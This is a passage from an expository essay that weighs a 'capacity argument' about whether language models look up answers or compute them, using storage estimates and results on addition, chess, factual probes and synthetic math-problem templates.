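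Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so they can get the same sum right on one run and wrong on the next. We can count an input as answered correctly if the model gets it right on more than half of the runs. If the model's error rate is 1% over random inputs and runs, at most 2% of the inputs can fail this standard, because the model gets each of those wrong at least half the time.

Testing a sample of inputs can support a claim about the share a model answers correctly, but it can't guarantee a correct answer to any particular untested input. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gets a guarantee for addition by restricting what the model sees. A model with 0.8 billion parameters learns to add one column at a time, while ordinary software shows it only the two digits and the carry. Either digit can be blank, so there are only 242 possible views. The model handles all of them correctly,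 so it can add numbers of any length correctly when the software moves it from column to column. Mohsenvand also proves that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee for models that reread their own earlier steps, as chatbots do when they reason.

### Why an ordinary test gives no estimate

The multiplication study also shows what goes wrong when the sample isn't uniform. Gemma 4 E2B, another small model, got 28.8% of all 16,991 test problems right. The full space, from one-digit pairs to three-digit times four-digit numbers, has about 9.8 million problems, so one might put the success set at 2.8 million. But nearly half of the test consists of two-digit pairs, which make up less than a tenth of a percent of the space and are among the easiest. Using the accuracy that Bolton and colleagues report for each size separately, the estimate is only about 198,000, or 2% of the space. (Even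 this is rough, since about a third of it rests on eight correct answers.)

Questions that people ask are even further from a uniform sample. People type 25 + 25 far more often than 4,816,203,957 + 7,730,418,266, and the sums they type are also the most likely to be in the training text. A model with a table of a million common sums might correctly answer 300 out of 300 sums taken from users' messages, but its success set would be only a hundred-trillionth of the 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits.

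For most subjects, we can't multiply a model's accuracy by the number of possible questions, because nobody has defined the full set of questions or a way to sample from it evenly. A 90% score on a medical exam, for example, covers only that exam's questions. It may be excellent evidence that the model is useful, but it can't be converted into a number of lookup-table entries.

### Counting the same question many times

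Even a fair sample can lead to a misleading count if many of the inputs are effectively the same question. For each pair of numbers, the 810 billion versions of Priya's problem include a million that differ only in names and objects. A model that ignored those details would need only the 9-million-bit table of sums, and a model with 8 billion parameters could store more than 3,000 copies of it. The figure of 810 billion therefore rules out only a table with a separate entry for each exact text, and hardly anyone believes that models use such a table.

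The number of inputs a model answers correctly can be inflated without limit. Putting a random twenty-digit reference number in front of "What is the capital of France?" creates 10²⁰ possible inputs, and a model that ignores the number can answer all of them with a single stored fact.

The count should therefore treat equivalent inputs as one. The rule for merging them must not require solving the task, so it can't group pairs of numbers by their sum. It can ignore the names and the order of the two numbers, and ignoring the order halves the count. The model still has to pick the numbers out of the sentence, but every retrieval account weaker than an exact lookup table already allows for that.

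### Addition

Addition is a good test because merging does little to shrink it. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers if leading zeros are allowed, and 81% as many if they aren't. A random sum carries about 3.32n + 0.7 bits, which is the information in n random digits and a little more for the possible extra digit. A model with a trillion parameters can store 3.6 × 10¹² bits at 3.6 bits per parameter:

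| Digits in each number | Pairs | Bits in the full table | Size compared with capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1/340,000 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 1/21 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 6 times |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 900 million times |
| 30 | 10⁶⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁶² | 3 × 10⁴⁹ times |

The full table fits at five digits but not at six. Merging pairs that differ only in order still leaves the six-digit table about three times too large. The merged six-digit table would fit under the more generous counting ceiling of 16 bits per parameter, but the seven-digit one would still be 75 times too large.

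Perfect scores on short sums are not evidence against a lookup table. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gets 100% accuracy on simple addition without post-training, but a table of the sums of every pair of numbers below 1,000 would take up less than 0.05% of that model's capacity.

Current models go well past the limit. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten models 20 sums at each of five lengths. The setup allowed written reasoning but included no calculator. The results for four of the models were:

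| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro is the most useful of these for the calculation because its size is public. With 1.6 trillion parameters, it can store about 5.8 × 10¹² bits. The table for ten-digit sums is about 300 million times larger than that, even after merging. If the model stored as many of the table's entries as would fit, the chance that they included all 20 randomly chosen sums would be about 1 in 10¹⁶⁹. Although 20 sums is a small sample, sampling luck could not plausibly account for a gap that large.

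Biased sampling is a more serious worry. Mohsenvand generated the problems with a program and a fixed seed, but does not say that every pair was equally likely. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) drew its pairs uniformly, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits. It tested models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and most of these already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The grading was also lenient, since a reply counted as correct if any number in it matched the sum.

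Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they were already enough for the capacity argument. There are 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a model with 1% accuracy would answer 10³⁸ of them correctly. Each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100, so the number answered correctly keeps growing unless accuracy also falls by at least a factor of 100. Gemini 4 Argon scored 18 out of 20 at 300 digits and 9 out of 20 at 1,000. If the draws were uniform, the lower score still supports an accuracy of at least a quarter, and a quarter of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ pairs at 1,000 digits is vastly more than all 10⁶⁰⁰ pairs at 300.

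These models reason before they answer, but this doesn't affect the count. Reasoning adds no storage, because everything the model writes comes from its weights, the question and the random choice of tokens. Some models also do fairly well without reasoning. In *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, generated the sums of three ten-digit numbers digit by digit and got 86.26% of the tokens right. The success set requires the share of whole sums it got right, which may differ from this figure. If each of eleven digits independently had an 86.26% chance of being right, about a fifth of the sums would be correct, or 2 × 10²⁹ of the 10³⁰ possible problems. The true share could be well above or below a fifth, and the table would still be too large to fit.

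Grouping pairs by their sum would help the nearest-example account at ten digits, but not at thirty. Ten-digit pairs have only about 2 × 10¹⁰ different sums, and a list of them would fit in a trillion parameters. At thirty digits, no sum comes from more than 10³⁰ pairs, so a model that answers 86% of the 10⁶⁰ pairs correctly must be able to produce at least 8.6 × 10²⁹ different answers. It cannot have stored them all, however it matches questions to answers. The model must build sums from the digits in the question, which a short procedure can do for the whole table.

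### Chess

Chess has no short procedure for perfect play that anyone could learn at school. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, chose it as a task where they considered memorization futile. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess, removed duplicate positions, and had the chess program Stockfish 16 estimate the player's chance of winning after each legal move. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, which they sorted into 128 classes. They trained transformers to predict the class from the position and the move. To play, a model scores every legal move and picks the best one, without searching through possible continuations. The largest model, with 270 million parameters, got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

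Each training label is one of 128 classes and carries at most 7 bits, so the labels together carry at most 1.07 × 10¹¹ bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 9.7 × 10⁸ bits, less than a hundredth of that total. Even at 16 bits per parameter, it could store only a twenty-fifth of the total. On these figures, the model cannot have stored all its training labels.

The margin is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Most legal moves are bad, so the labels cluster near zero and carry less than 7 bits each. A player also needs only the best move, not the labels. The training set has about 530 million positions with roughly 30 legal moves each, so storing the best move takes about 5 bits per position, or about 2.6 billion bits in total. That is less than three times the measured capacity and below the 16-bit ceiling of 4.3 billion bits. Counting bits alone therefore doesn't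 securely rule out a model of this size storing the best move for every position it trained on.

This one probably did not, because it saw each label fewer than three times on average, and the capacity experiments with facts and random strings needed far more repetition than that. Ruoss and colleagues also found no overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples at the expense of new ones. They did see it in models with 7 million parameters or more when they trained on only 10,000 games. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a model with 243 million parameters on a much larger collection, about 100 billion positions, and it solved 97.6% of the same puzzle set. They found no overfitting either, which they think is likely due to the size of the data relative to the model. During training, the model saw only about one in seven of the positions,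 once each.

Ruoss and colleagues' own argument is that nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, which they write "rules out memorization as a possible explanation". Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training set. Even if the model solved all 133 of those by recall, it still solved 95.3% of the other 9,867, which it can't have done by recalling the same positions. The overlap was larger for positions from ordinary games, at 14.7%, mostly because players repeat the same openings. This novelty argument is good, but it isn't about capacity, since it would work just as well against a model with unlimited storage.

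We also can't use 95.4% to estimate the share of all chess positions that the model can handle, because the puzzles aren't a uniform sample of legal positions. They come from real games, while most legal positions would look very strange to a chess player. Lichess also selects positions where one move is clearly better than the rest.

The overlap figures show that 98.67% of the puzzles are new, but not how many closely resemble a training position, so they don't test the separate hypothesis that the model recalls similar positions. A puzzle may differ from a training position only by a pawn on the far side of the board, and the same move may win in both. With 530 million positions to choose from, a model that copied the move from the nearest one would sometimes be right. It would also make bad mistakes, because one pawn can decide whether a sacrifice works.

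One way to test this is to remove a whole type of position from training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model of the same size on the same collection, but first took out about 2.5 million boards that had more pieces of a kind than a player starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops of one side on the same colour. Their model names a move directly, which Ruoss and colleagues had found to be a weaker method than scoring each move. It solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with the excluded kinds of board. On other boards, the model did worse the stranger they were:

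| Boards | Legal moves | Moves that match Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The puzzle scores are evidence against the model needing a close copy of the board, although a board with three queens can still look a lot like one with two. The last column fits recall of similar positions better, because if the model relied on recall, good moves would become rarer as the boards became less familiar. But that column also partly reflects how many good moves each position offers. On the shuffled starting positions, where several openings may be equally sound, 88.8% of the model's moves were among Stockfish's top ten. A model that had learned general ways of judging a position could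 also go wrong on a board with fifteen knights, where the usual judgements no longer apply.

The legal moves are harder to explain by the whole board's similarity to positions in the training games. No training game contained anything like fifteen knights, and copying a move from the most similar ordinary position would often mean moving a piece that isn't there. Mészáros and colleagues take the high rate of legal moves as evidence that the model applies the rules for each piece separately. This is a good explanation of how the model moves the knights, but it doesn't explain how the model chooses between them.

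## The capacity argument, premise by premise

With a figure for storage capacity and an estimate of the success set, we can state the capacity argument in full. It has four premises:

1. A pure lookup gives correct answers, beyond what lucky guesses would produce, only to inputs for which it has entries.
2. Each entry takes up at least b bits.
3. The model's weights hold at most C bits.
4. The number of inputs the model answers correctly, multiplied by b, is greater than C.

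Suppose the model is a pure lookup. By the first premise, it has at least one entry for every input in its success set. By the second and fourth, those entries take up more than C bits, but by the third, the weights can hold at most C bits. So the model is not a pure lookup. For ten-digit addition on DeepSeek V4-Pro, the entries would need about 300 million times the available space.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. It applies only to the task in the fourth premise, so a model could use a procedure to add numbers and still look up the capital of France in a table.

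### Inputs without entries

The first premise is nearly true by definition. If a question has ten possible answers and the store contains nothing relevant to it, a lookup can only pick an answer at random, and it will be right one time in ten.

Some critics mean a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs and gives each group one answer. *Representation in large language models* illustrates this with an English-French translator that compares words by their pairs of letters. Nobody has entered "kitty", but it shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator gives "chaton", the French for "kitten". If an entry has to match the exact text, the first premise is false of this translator.

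One can reply by counting groups of texts instead of exact texts. The translator then has the same weakness as the nearest-example account, since it would also turn "bitten" into "chaton". However well a table groups its inputs, it needs a separate entry for each different answer, and thirty-digit sums have too many different answers to store.

The paper's own reply is that such groups are stored representations of input features, so a fuzzy-table account still explains the model by what it represents. That may be right, but the capacity argument doesn't depend on it.

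### What an entry costs

A lookup table for ten-digit addition can omit the inputs and store only the sums, which take about 34 bits each. An ordinary table also stores the two numbers being added, which take about 66 bits, so counting 100 bits per entry would overstate the storage needed.

*Learned Static Function Data Structures* (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a list of web addresses, each labelled good, AI slop or phishing. A hashed table can store the labels in less than 2 bits per address, however long the addresses are. For simplicity, suppose there are only two labels. The table is a long row of bits, and a hash function, which is a fixed scrambling rule, turns each address into a selection of positions in the row. The label is "phishing" if the number of ones at those positions is odd and "good" if it is even. Each address gives one equation about the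 row, and building the table means finding a row that satisfies all the equations. With a fully random hash function, a row with exactly as many bits as there are addresses works about 29% of the time, and software can try another function if the first fails.

The row contains no addresses, so it can't be used to check whether a given address was entered. It returns a label for any input, and the label for a new address is arbitrary. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove a similar result for a store that has to separate patternless facts from false claims in limited space. In their idealised setting, the most efficient store assigns high confidence to some falsehoods instead of abstaining. Fluent, confident replies to new questions are therefore evidence against a table only if they are right more often than chance allows.

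No table can save space on the answers it stores if they are unrelated. *Static Retrieval Revisited* (Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum for n inputs with v-bit answers as nv bits, since there are 2^(nv) ways to assign the answers and the store needs a different state for each. A fair estimate of a table's size should therefore count only the answers. This reduces the estimate for the addition table by two-thirds, which makes little difference because the table is hundreds of millions of times too large.

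The estimate of the storage needed should also allow for mistakes, because a store that may sometimes be wrong needs less space. Suppose a one-bit store is used to answer three unrelated yes-or-no questions. If the bit records the answer to one question and the other two are guessed, two answers are right on average. If the bit instead records the majority answer, and that answer is given to all three questions, the average rises to 2.25, because all three answers agree in two of the eight possible cases and two of the three agree in the other six.

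For independent answers, each equally likely to be any of M options, the minimum cost per input at accuracy a is

log₂ M − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂(M − 1)

where H(a) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probability a. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, explain the formula by counting. With n questions, there are Mⁿ possible answer keys. A list of replies that is right on a share a of the questions will do for every key that differs from it only in the remaining places. There are about 2^(nH(a)) ways to choose those places, and M − 1 wrong options at each of them, so one list will do for about 2^(nH(a)) × (M − 1)^((1−a)n) keys. Dividing Mⁿ by this number gives the number of different lists that the store must be able to hold. The formula is the logarithm of the result, divided by n.

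With ten options and 90% accuracy, the required storage is 3.32 − 0.47 − 0.32, or about 2.5 bits per question. Storing eight-ninths of the answers exactly and guessing the rest would also give 90%, but would take nearly 3 bits per question. The formula gives a lower figure because it allows for more efficient codes that spread their errors over all the questions. This figure is an average over all inputs, right or wrong, so the total is the figure multiplied by the size of the whole input space, not just the number of inputs answered correctly.

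Bajić (2025), in *Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines*, applies the formula to image recognition and shows that with many options it simplifies to roughly a × log₂ M bits, where a is the accuracy and M is the number of options. A thirty-digit sum carries about 100 bits, so a table that is right 86% of the time needs about 86 bits per pair of numbers.

When questions have few options, a table needs few bits to reach modest accuracy. Wang and colleagues calculate that 160 bits can hold the exact answers to about 48 ten-option questions. The same 160 bits spread over 500 questions can give 35% accuracy, or about 174 correct answers. A capacity argument about a multiple-choice test should therefore use the formula, because counting 3.32 bits for every correct answer would exaggerate the size of the table.

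Answers take even less capacity to store when some are more likely than others. If 95% of the web addresses are good, 4% are slop and 1% are phishing, the labels need only about 0.32 bits each. Other factors increase the capacity needed. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* analyses simple linear models and finds that a context with k possible continuations takes k times as much capacity as a context with one.

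The 2026 paper offers this as theoretical intuition, not as a measurement of large models. If it holds for them, a model that allows for several good answers needs more capacity than an estimate based on one answer suggests.

### When the answers are related

The formula assumes that no answer helps to predict another, but in an addition table every answer does. Someone who knows that 347 + 586 is 933 can work out that 347 + 587 is 934, and a short procedure gives the whole table.

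The description length of a table is the number of bits in the shortest program or code that produces it. The full table for ten-digit addition has about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits, but Levesque's pamphlet, with its hundred small sums and four procedures, would fit in a few thousand bits. If the second premise means that every method of storage needs at least b bits per answer, it is false for addition, and this is the most serious objection to the capacity argument.

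Defenders can reply that the premise is about lookup tables, which have a separate entry for each input. The entry for 347 + 586 shares no storage with the entry for 347 + 587, so it needs enough space for its own answer. Read this way, the premise is true and the argument works, but it shows only that the weights store something shorter than the table, from which the model computes answers, rather than storing each answer separately.

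That much is true of any model that passes the test, because the weights and the program that runs them are together a description of every answer the model gives. The fourth premise is the substantive one, because only testing can establish that such a small description yields correct answers to so many inputs.

The argument does not identify the shorter description. There may be many, and the shortest may be useless in practice, because measures of program length disregard time and memory, as Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Perfect chess can be described very briefly by the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation, but no computer could finish the search. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so any description it uses must work within that limit. The existence of a short program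 for a table therefore does not show that a model contains that program.

### Whether a compressed table is still a table

A defender of retrieval might accept all this and reply that the model is still a table, only a compressed one. Hashed tables give some support to this reply. Checking a web address against a hashed table of dangerous sites takes a little arithmetic, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the table stores, and it would be odd to say that the table works out which sites are dangerous.

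Hermann and colleagues combine a table with a predictor. A small trained model takes a web address and gives a probability for each label, and the table stores only what is needed to correct the prediction. A label to which the predictor gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, as when a language model compresses text. On a collection of addresses with two about equally common labels, the combination needed 0.053 bits per address. A hashed table without a predictor would need at least 0.99.

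Combining a predictor with a table of corrections gives a continuous scale between tables and procedures. If the predictor is useless, the table has to store every answer. The table shrinks as the predictor improves, and a perfect predictor doesn't need one. A procedure for addition predicts every sum correctly, so it sits at the procedure end of the scale.

No particular point on the scale separates the two, but we can still ask how the storage grows. If each input needs some correction, however small, the total rises with the number of inputs. At 0.053 bits for each of the 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, the corrections would still need about 900,000 times the capacity of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Adding a digit to each number would multiply that by 100. The table account of addition therefore fails even if each entry is compressed by a constant factor. The model needs something whose size does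 not grow in proportion to the number of inputs, such as a procedure.

Calling the procedure a fully compressed table would make the word "table" too broad to distinguish looking up an answer from working it out, since it would also cover a pocket calculator and a child who has learned to carry digits when adding. *Representation in large language models* makes a related point about Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, arguing that a system can compress its data and also form and use representations of it.

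Shieber proposed that compactness is also a sign of intelligence, but Aaronson is reluctant to take a position on this. The question hardly arises for addition, since a few thousand bits are enough to specify the procedure and nobody thinks a calculator has a mind.

### Facts and procedures

Some knowledge can't be produced by a short procedure. The University of Science and Technology of China runs a computer-security contest called Hackergame, which started in 2014. Reasoning from other facts would not produce that year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses it as an example of knowledge that a model must store explicitly. Even when a founding year is known to fall within a 500-year range, specifying it takes about 9 bits.

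Li used this to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, and 1,311 remained after a check for ambiguous names and labels. Li excluded questions whose answers follow from a rule. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

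If developers had found ways to pack more facts into each parameter, newer models would score higher than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but by 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions for which only ten models had published scores.

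Li concludes that procedures compress and facts do not. The flat trend for facts is good evidence that facts do not compress, and it fits the capacity experiments. The rise on GPQA is weaker evidence that procedures do, because developers may also have trained later models on more questions of that kind. Even so, storage space was evidently not what limited the earlier models on GPQA.

The second premise is therefore most secure for isolated facts, which almost everyone agrees models retrieve. For skills such as addition, where retrieval is disputed, the premise has to be read in the narrower sense.

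Many questions can be answered by combining stored facts. Suppose a model stores the founding years of 10,000 universities at 9 bits each, or 90,000 bits in total. It can then work out how many years apart any two were founded, which makes about 50 million questions. A table of those answers would need around 450 million bits, or 5,000 times as much. Wang and colleagues describe such cases by counting only the independent facts. They trained language models on random facts and found that errors rose as the number of facts grew, though the rise came later in models with more trainable parameters. When many questions depended on the same few facts, the models could handle more questions before errors rose. Such reasoning lets a model answer more questions from the same stored facts, but it does not remove the limit on memory.

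The capacity argument works only for tasks much larger than the university example. The table of 450 million bits would fit in an 8-billion-parameter model more than 60 times over, so a perfect score on all 50 million questions would not rule out that the model had stored the table.

### What counts as the model's memory

The third premise limits only what the weights can hold, so the tests behind the fourth premise must switch off web search and calculators.

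Documents in the prompt are also outside the weights, but they are easier to account for. A prompt of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 million bits, which we can add to C. These extra bits make no difference for a table of ten-digit sums, but they matter a great deal for a test on a company's price list if the prompt contains that list.

Some language models contain lookup tables, so the capacity argument should not be read as proof that language models have none. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) studies Chorus, a module that uses a hash of the last few tokens to find a row of numbers in a table and feeds those numbers into many layers of an ordinary transformer. Earlier experiments with Chorus attached tables of up to 9.6 billion parameters to a transformer of only 21 million. The capacity argument still applies to these tables, because their entries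 are parameters and count towards C. The model as a whole is also not a pure lookup, because it uses the numbers from the table in further calculation rather than returning them as an answer.

The number of parameters in most commercial models is secret, but Li's method gives a rough estimate. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates this large are uncertain because only two of the open-weight models used for calibration have more than a trillion parameters. Refusals to answer also distort the results, which is how Li explains an estimate of only 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8, far below its predecessors. The addition argument holds despite errors of this size. Even with 15.1 trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each, a model's capacity would be about 30 million times too small for the table of ten-digit sums.

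### Small tests and common questions

Most attempts to use the argument fail at the fourth premise. Suppose a public benchmark has 10,000 questions and each answer takes 100 bits, for a total of a million bits. A model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29,000 benchmarks of that size, so we can't tell from counting bits alone whether a perfect score on one of them came from retrieval.

Multiple-choice tests need even less storage. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so its complete answer key fits in 396 bits, which about 110 parameters could hold. Storage capacity therefore has no bearing on whether a model has memorized the key. Finding that out requires checking what its training data contained and how it behaves on fresh questions.

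Everyday use does not support the capacity argument much either, because people ask the same things over and over. Suppose there are a trillion different questions, each asked with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most common is asked a tenth as often as the first. The top 100 million would then account for about two-thirds of everything people ask. At 100 bits per answer, a table of answers to them would take up 10 billion bits, roughly a third of what an 8-billion-parameter model can store. Real questions may be less repetitive than this, particularly when users paste in their own documents or code, but a model could still satisfy most of its users most of the time with a table that fits easily in its weights.

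The argument requires a task with a vast number of inputs that differ in more than wording. It must also be possible to sample those inputs fairly and check the answers. Arithmetic, sorting long lists, reversing strings and running short programs on random inputs all meet these conditions.

### Counting and novelty

People often confuse the capacity argument with another argument against retrieval, the argument from novelty. It holds that if the answer to a question was nowhere in the training data, the model cannot have stored it during training, however much room it had. To use this argument, we have to know what was in the data. The capacity argument works even if the data are secret, because it depends on knowing the size of the model and the size of the task.

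The chess puzzles were mainly evidence of novelty, and so is an experiment with the board game Othello that *Representation in large language models* describes. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without telling it the rules. They then trained it again on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, and tested it on ordinary games. It chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% at best in the original test. A table of the training sequences would have had no entries for many of the test positions.

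The counting argument needs huge numbers of inputs, but a single case can be enough to show novelty. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

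This proof is long, but a large model could still memorize it, so the capacity argument can't show that Claude didn't recite it. Even at a generous 500 bits per line, the proof would take up 8.5 billion bits, and a model with a trillion parameters could store it more than 400 times. The reason to think Claude did not recite it is that no proof had been published.

That reason is strong, but it depends on a claim about the training data. Williams also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. Nothing in the report suggests that Claude had access to the draft, and turning even a correct 900-page proof into 17 million lines of Lean would take an enormous amount of work. But unpublished texts can still circulate, and outsiders who cannot inspect a model's training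 data have to take a text's absence from it partly on trust.

A result can also be new even if it relies heavily on existing work. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6%. No text contained a proof of the new figure, so Claude could not have retrieved one. But Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the work as "drawing on extensive prior research", and many of the methods may well have been in the training data, in which case Claude could have recalled them.

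## Whether the argument reaches templates

If Claude recalled known methods and applied them to a new problem, it reused stored material without looking up an answer. The template account describes the same process on a smaller scale, and counting inputs cannot refute it.

The template for Priya's stamp problem might take 500 bits to store. If the numbers grow from three digits to ten, the template covers about 8 × 10²⁵ versions instead of 810 billion, but its size stays the same. All templates that use addition can share a single procedure for it.

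Extending the capacity argument to templates requires counting templates instead of inputs and showing that they would not fit in the model, which is much harder. At 500 bits per template, a model with 8 billion parameters has room for about 58 million templates, which may be more than are needed for school mathematics.

### Counting solution templates

In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2024, Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu worked with Allen-Zhu and Li on a task that has too many templates to store. Real exercises were unsuitable. GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, has only about 7,500 training questions, and so at most that many solution templates. A model trained on web text may also have seen the same problems with other numbers. Ye and colleagues therefore wrote software to generate problems and trained small models from scratch only on these.

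Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of film studios in a school and the number of backpacks in each studio. One sentence might give a number outright, while another defines a quantity as 12 more than the sum of two others. The sentences come in random order, and some describe quantities that the answer doesn't need. The solution computes the necessary quantities one operation at a time. To keep the arithmetic easy, numbers wrap around at 23 as hours do at 12, so 17 + 13 gives 7.

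Ye and colleagues turn a solution into a solution template by replacing every number with 0, renaming the variables in order of appearance, and replacing the name of each quantity with its type. The two types are quantities that a sentence in the problem defines and totals that the model has to work out from several of those quantities. Two solutions share a template if they carry out the same operations on the same arrangement of earlier results, even if their stories and numbers differ.

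Ye and colleagues estimated the number of templates from how often random solutions share one. Their method relies on the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely because they form 253 pairs. With 7 billion equally common templates, a repeat becomes likely only after about 100,000 solutions. They estimated at least 7 billion templates for solutions with 15 operations, the longest in their medium training set, and at least 90 trillion for solutions with 21 operations, the longest in their hard set.

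The main model was a version of GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 360 million bits. Storing even one bit per template would take 19 times that capacity for the medium set and 250,000 times for the hard set. At 16 bits per parameter, one bit per template would still take more than four times the model's capacity for the medium set. Actually storing the templates would take far more than one bit each, since picking one out of 7 billion takes 33 bits.

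The model nevertheless solved nearly all the problems that were as long as the longest in its training data, and most of the longer ones:

| Training problems | Longest in training | Longer | Longest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium: up to 15 operations | 99.3% (15 operations) | 92.0% (20) | 77.9% (23) |
| Hard: up to 21 operations | 99.5% (21 operations) | 96.0% (28) | 84.3% (32) |

Each figure comes from 4,096 problems, and a solution counts only if every step is correct. The figures slightly overstate typical performance because they are the best results from two training runs and two ways of generating the text.

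Ye and colleagues also made sure that the test templates were new. They used a hash function to sort all templates into 23 groups, then trained on 17 and tested on the other six. The longer problems were new in any case, because no solution in training had that many operations. So the experiment supports both the capacity argument and the argument from novelty.

The effect of depth also suggests that storage did not limit these models. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store about 2 bits per parameter whatever their depth, so if these models relied on stored templates, more parameters should help at any depth. Yet a 20-layer model solved 99.8% of the 21-operation problems, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters solved 71.7%. (The gap was smaller, 99.6% against 92.1%, when the question came before the rest of the problem.) More layers let a model do more calculation before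 each token, which helps it work out a solution but doesn't help it store more solutions.

Ye and colleagues then looked for signs of planning inside the model. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, which quantities the solution would need. Using activity from before the model had written any of its solution, the classifier was right 99.6% of the time on 21-operation problems. The model's solutions hardly ever included an unnecessary step. The classifier's accuracy shows that the information is present before the model starts writing, but not how the model worked it out.

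### How large a template is

This model therefore cannot be storing whole solutions, but it could be storing shorter patterns. Every solution is a chain of small steps, and the rules that generate the problems allow only about seven kinds of step. A step can set a quantity to a number, copy an earlier result, add or multiply a number and an earlier result, or add, subtract or multiply two earlier results.

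Templates for seven kinds of step would take a few hundred bits. Because the numbers wrap around at 23, complete tables for addition, subtraction and multiplication have only 1,587 entries and take about 7,200 bits. The model could store all of this more than 40,000 times.

Between single steps and whole solutions there are templates of every length. A rough count treats each sequence of steps as one template and divides the model's 360 million bits among them:

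| Steps in each template | Possible templates | Bits available for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 51 million |
| 3 | 343 | 1 million |
| 5 | 16,807 | 21,000 |
| 8 | 5.8 million | 62 |
| 10 | 282 million | 1.3 |

Recording the kind of each step in a ten-step template takes 28 bits, so the model cannot store all the ten-step templates. The count of templates is approximate, because it includes some sequences that never occur and ignores which earlier result each step uses. Including the choice of earlier results would make the longer templates more numerous. Still, the count puts the limit for this model somewhere below ten steps. A model with a trillion parameters would have nearly 13,000 bits for each ten-step template, so the argument rules out much less for the largest models.

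One can also make a template more general instead of shorter. The template "Find a quantity whose inputs are all known, work it out, and repeat until you reach the one in the question" covers every problem in both sets. It is both a pattern with open slots and an algorithm. The hard set therefore has 90 trillion templates, seven, or one, depending on how "template" is defined, and the capacity argument applies only under the first definition. With one-step templates, the retrieval account becomes a fragment account, which also has to explain how the model chooses and orders the steps.

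Keeping the test templates out of training doesn't rule out template retrieval either, because Ye and colleagues held back only whole solutions. Nearly every run of two or three steps in the test problems must have occurred in training. One could test for shorter templates by holding back particular short sequences, for instance by never letting a multiplication follow a subtraction in the training problems.

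It is also uncertain how far these results apply to models trained mostly on web text. In 2024, Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar problems with simpler arithmetic and five worked examples, and it was close to guessing on problems needing 11 or more operations. Their experiment shows that a small transformer can learn to solve such problems without storing whole solutions, given enough suitable practice, but it doesn't show whether a commercial model had that practice.

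### Combinations that no text contains

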